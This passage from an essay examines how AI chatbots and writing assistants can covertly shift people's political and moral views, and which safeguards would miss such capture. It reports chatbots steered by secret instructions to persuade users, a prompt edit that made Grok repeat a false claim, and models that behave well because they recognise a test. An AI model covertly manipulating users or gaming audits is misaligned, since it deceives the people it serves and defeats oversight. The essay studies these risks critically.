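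False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it did not become more convincing. Someone who controls an AI tool could therefore persuade people with true statements that all support one view, and fact-checkers would not find any errors.

Other results are less alarming. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements and found no sign that the chatbot was more persuasive. In all these experiments, researchers also paid people to discuss a subject they might otherwise have ignored.

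Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could secretly change people's views during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Those participants' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support for a specific proposal, which could not be distinguished from zero. In a comparison group, a single open conversation on the subject moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

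The secret version had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. But rarity wasn't the whole explanation, since people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

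People who open a tool for moral deliberation have already decided to discuss the contested question, so whoever controlled the tool would not have to wait for a chance to raise it. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is half the effect of the open conversation, but five times that of the eight-week campaign.

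AI can also influence people while they write down their own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI writing assistant that favoured one answer changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* later extended this to other issues, such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the AI's position, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that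 people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start reacting to the ones on the screen.

The evidence on moral judgments is thinner. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a classic dilemma after an AI argued against their view. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* involved only 53 people, who rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter judgment and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for a more lenient one. Participants found the chatbot that argued with them no more or less convincing than one that made small talk.

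The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer a second time, which could explain the changes. The researchers report that further checks ruled this explanation out. A larger experiment that pushed some extreme ratings further from the middle would settle whether the chatbot caused the changes.

Even small effects can matter when a company has many users. If a campaign changed the views of 1% of OpenAI's weekly users, that would be 12 million people. But they would live in many countries and care about different issues. No experiment has followed people for the years that a long reflection would take.

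### Schools, churches and newspapers

People in power have long tried to control the places where others learn right from wrong. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each German prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his whole territory, and subjects who disagreed could leave. Centuries later, the distribution of Catholics and Protestants in Germany still roughly matches the princes' choices.

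Schools can have lasting effects too. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, found in surveys from 1996 and 2006 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme anti-Semitic views. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared American towns that did and did not get the channel between 1996 and 2000, and estimated that it raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the eight-week chatbot campaign looks more like a cable channel than like Nazi schooling, which lasted for years and had the support of the rest of the state.

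The clearest difference between AI and these institutions is that fewer people are needed to take control of it. A government that wants to change what schools teach depends on thousands of teachers, and some of them will refuse, complain to a newspaper or quietly teach the old lesson. In May 2025 a single xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public until the company removed the warning. The removal also shows that a company can undo such a change quickly if it wants to.

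An AI tutor can also talk to each child alone, so parents might never hear what it tells other people's children. But researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, or restore last month's prompt and compare the answers, as the *New York Times* did, and nobody can do that with a priest or a teacher. AI could therefore be both easier to capture and easier to inspect than any earlier institution, if outsiders have access to it. If people also rely on the same AI to judge whether someone has captured it, it differs from earlier institutions in kind and not only in degree.

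### What each safeguard would miss

Competition between providers prevents one company from choosing everybody's conclusion. But competing AIs can still be slanted, and people may choose the one that agrees with them. The two models in Convovo's test agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, in a handoff, rival AIs must agree before anyone acts on their plan. That rule would have protected voters from both models' slants, but it would have left them with almost no recommendations. The rule fails if the companies collude, so he wants outside investigators to check for that. It also fails if one government has imposed the same values on all of them.

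When a company publishes its principles and prompts, critics can quote its promises back to it. After Grok searched for Musk's opinions, xAI posted its new prompt online, including a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. But a published prompt doesn't reveal the training data, the graders or a hidden loyalty, and it may not be complete. Begeek reports that Convovo's researchers found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions, which the researchers could not see.

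Outside audits examine a model's behaviour. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so auditors who keep asking the same questions can notice a change. They can compare the answers given before and after an update, or to users of different religions, without knowing the right answer to a moral question. Audits work less well when a slant was there from the start, or when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues devised their method partly because such recognition makes many ordinary tests hard to interpret.

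Warning users about bias has limited effect. In the experiments with writing assistants, warnings made no difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced the change in belief by only 28%. The model was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, so the warning made people more resistant to what was probably good advice. Someone who wanted to stop an honest deliberation could likewise accuse its tools of bias.

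Public ownership would remove the influence of private owners but could give more influence to whoever governs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project involving several parties, which would make it harder for any one government to take control. Its members would still have to agree on the AI's principles. Groups without a state to represent them, such as religious minorities, might have no say, and animals and future people couldn't take part.

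Dissenters need access to the tools and to the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small, freely available model could become as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o if another model picked the most convincing of its possible replies. A poorly funded group could therefore afford a capable advocate, but so could fraudsters. Organisers could set the method of choosing participants and the closing date before anyone knows which side is ahead, and let opponents watch the draw. This would remove the advantages in the two examples above at almost no expense. It would not change what the AI tells participants between the draw and the closing date, so dissenters would need a right to reply in the same conversation, while participants are still making up their minds. A community that rejects AI advisers on religious grounds would gain little from an AI advocate and would need time to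 speak to the participants in person.
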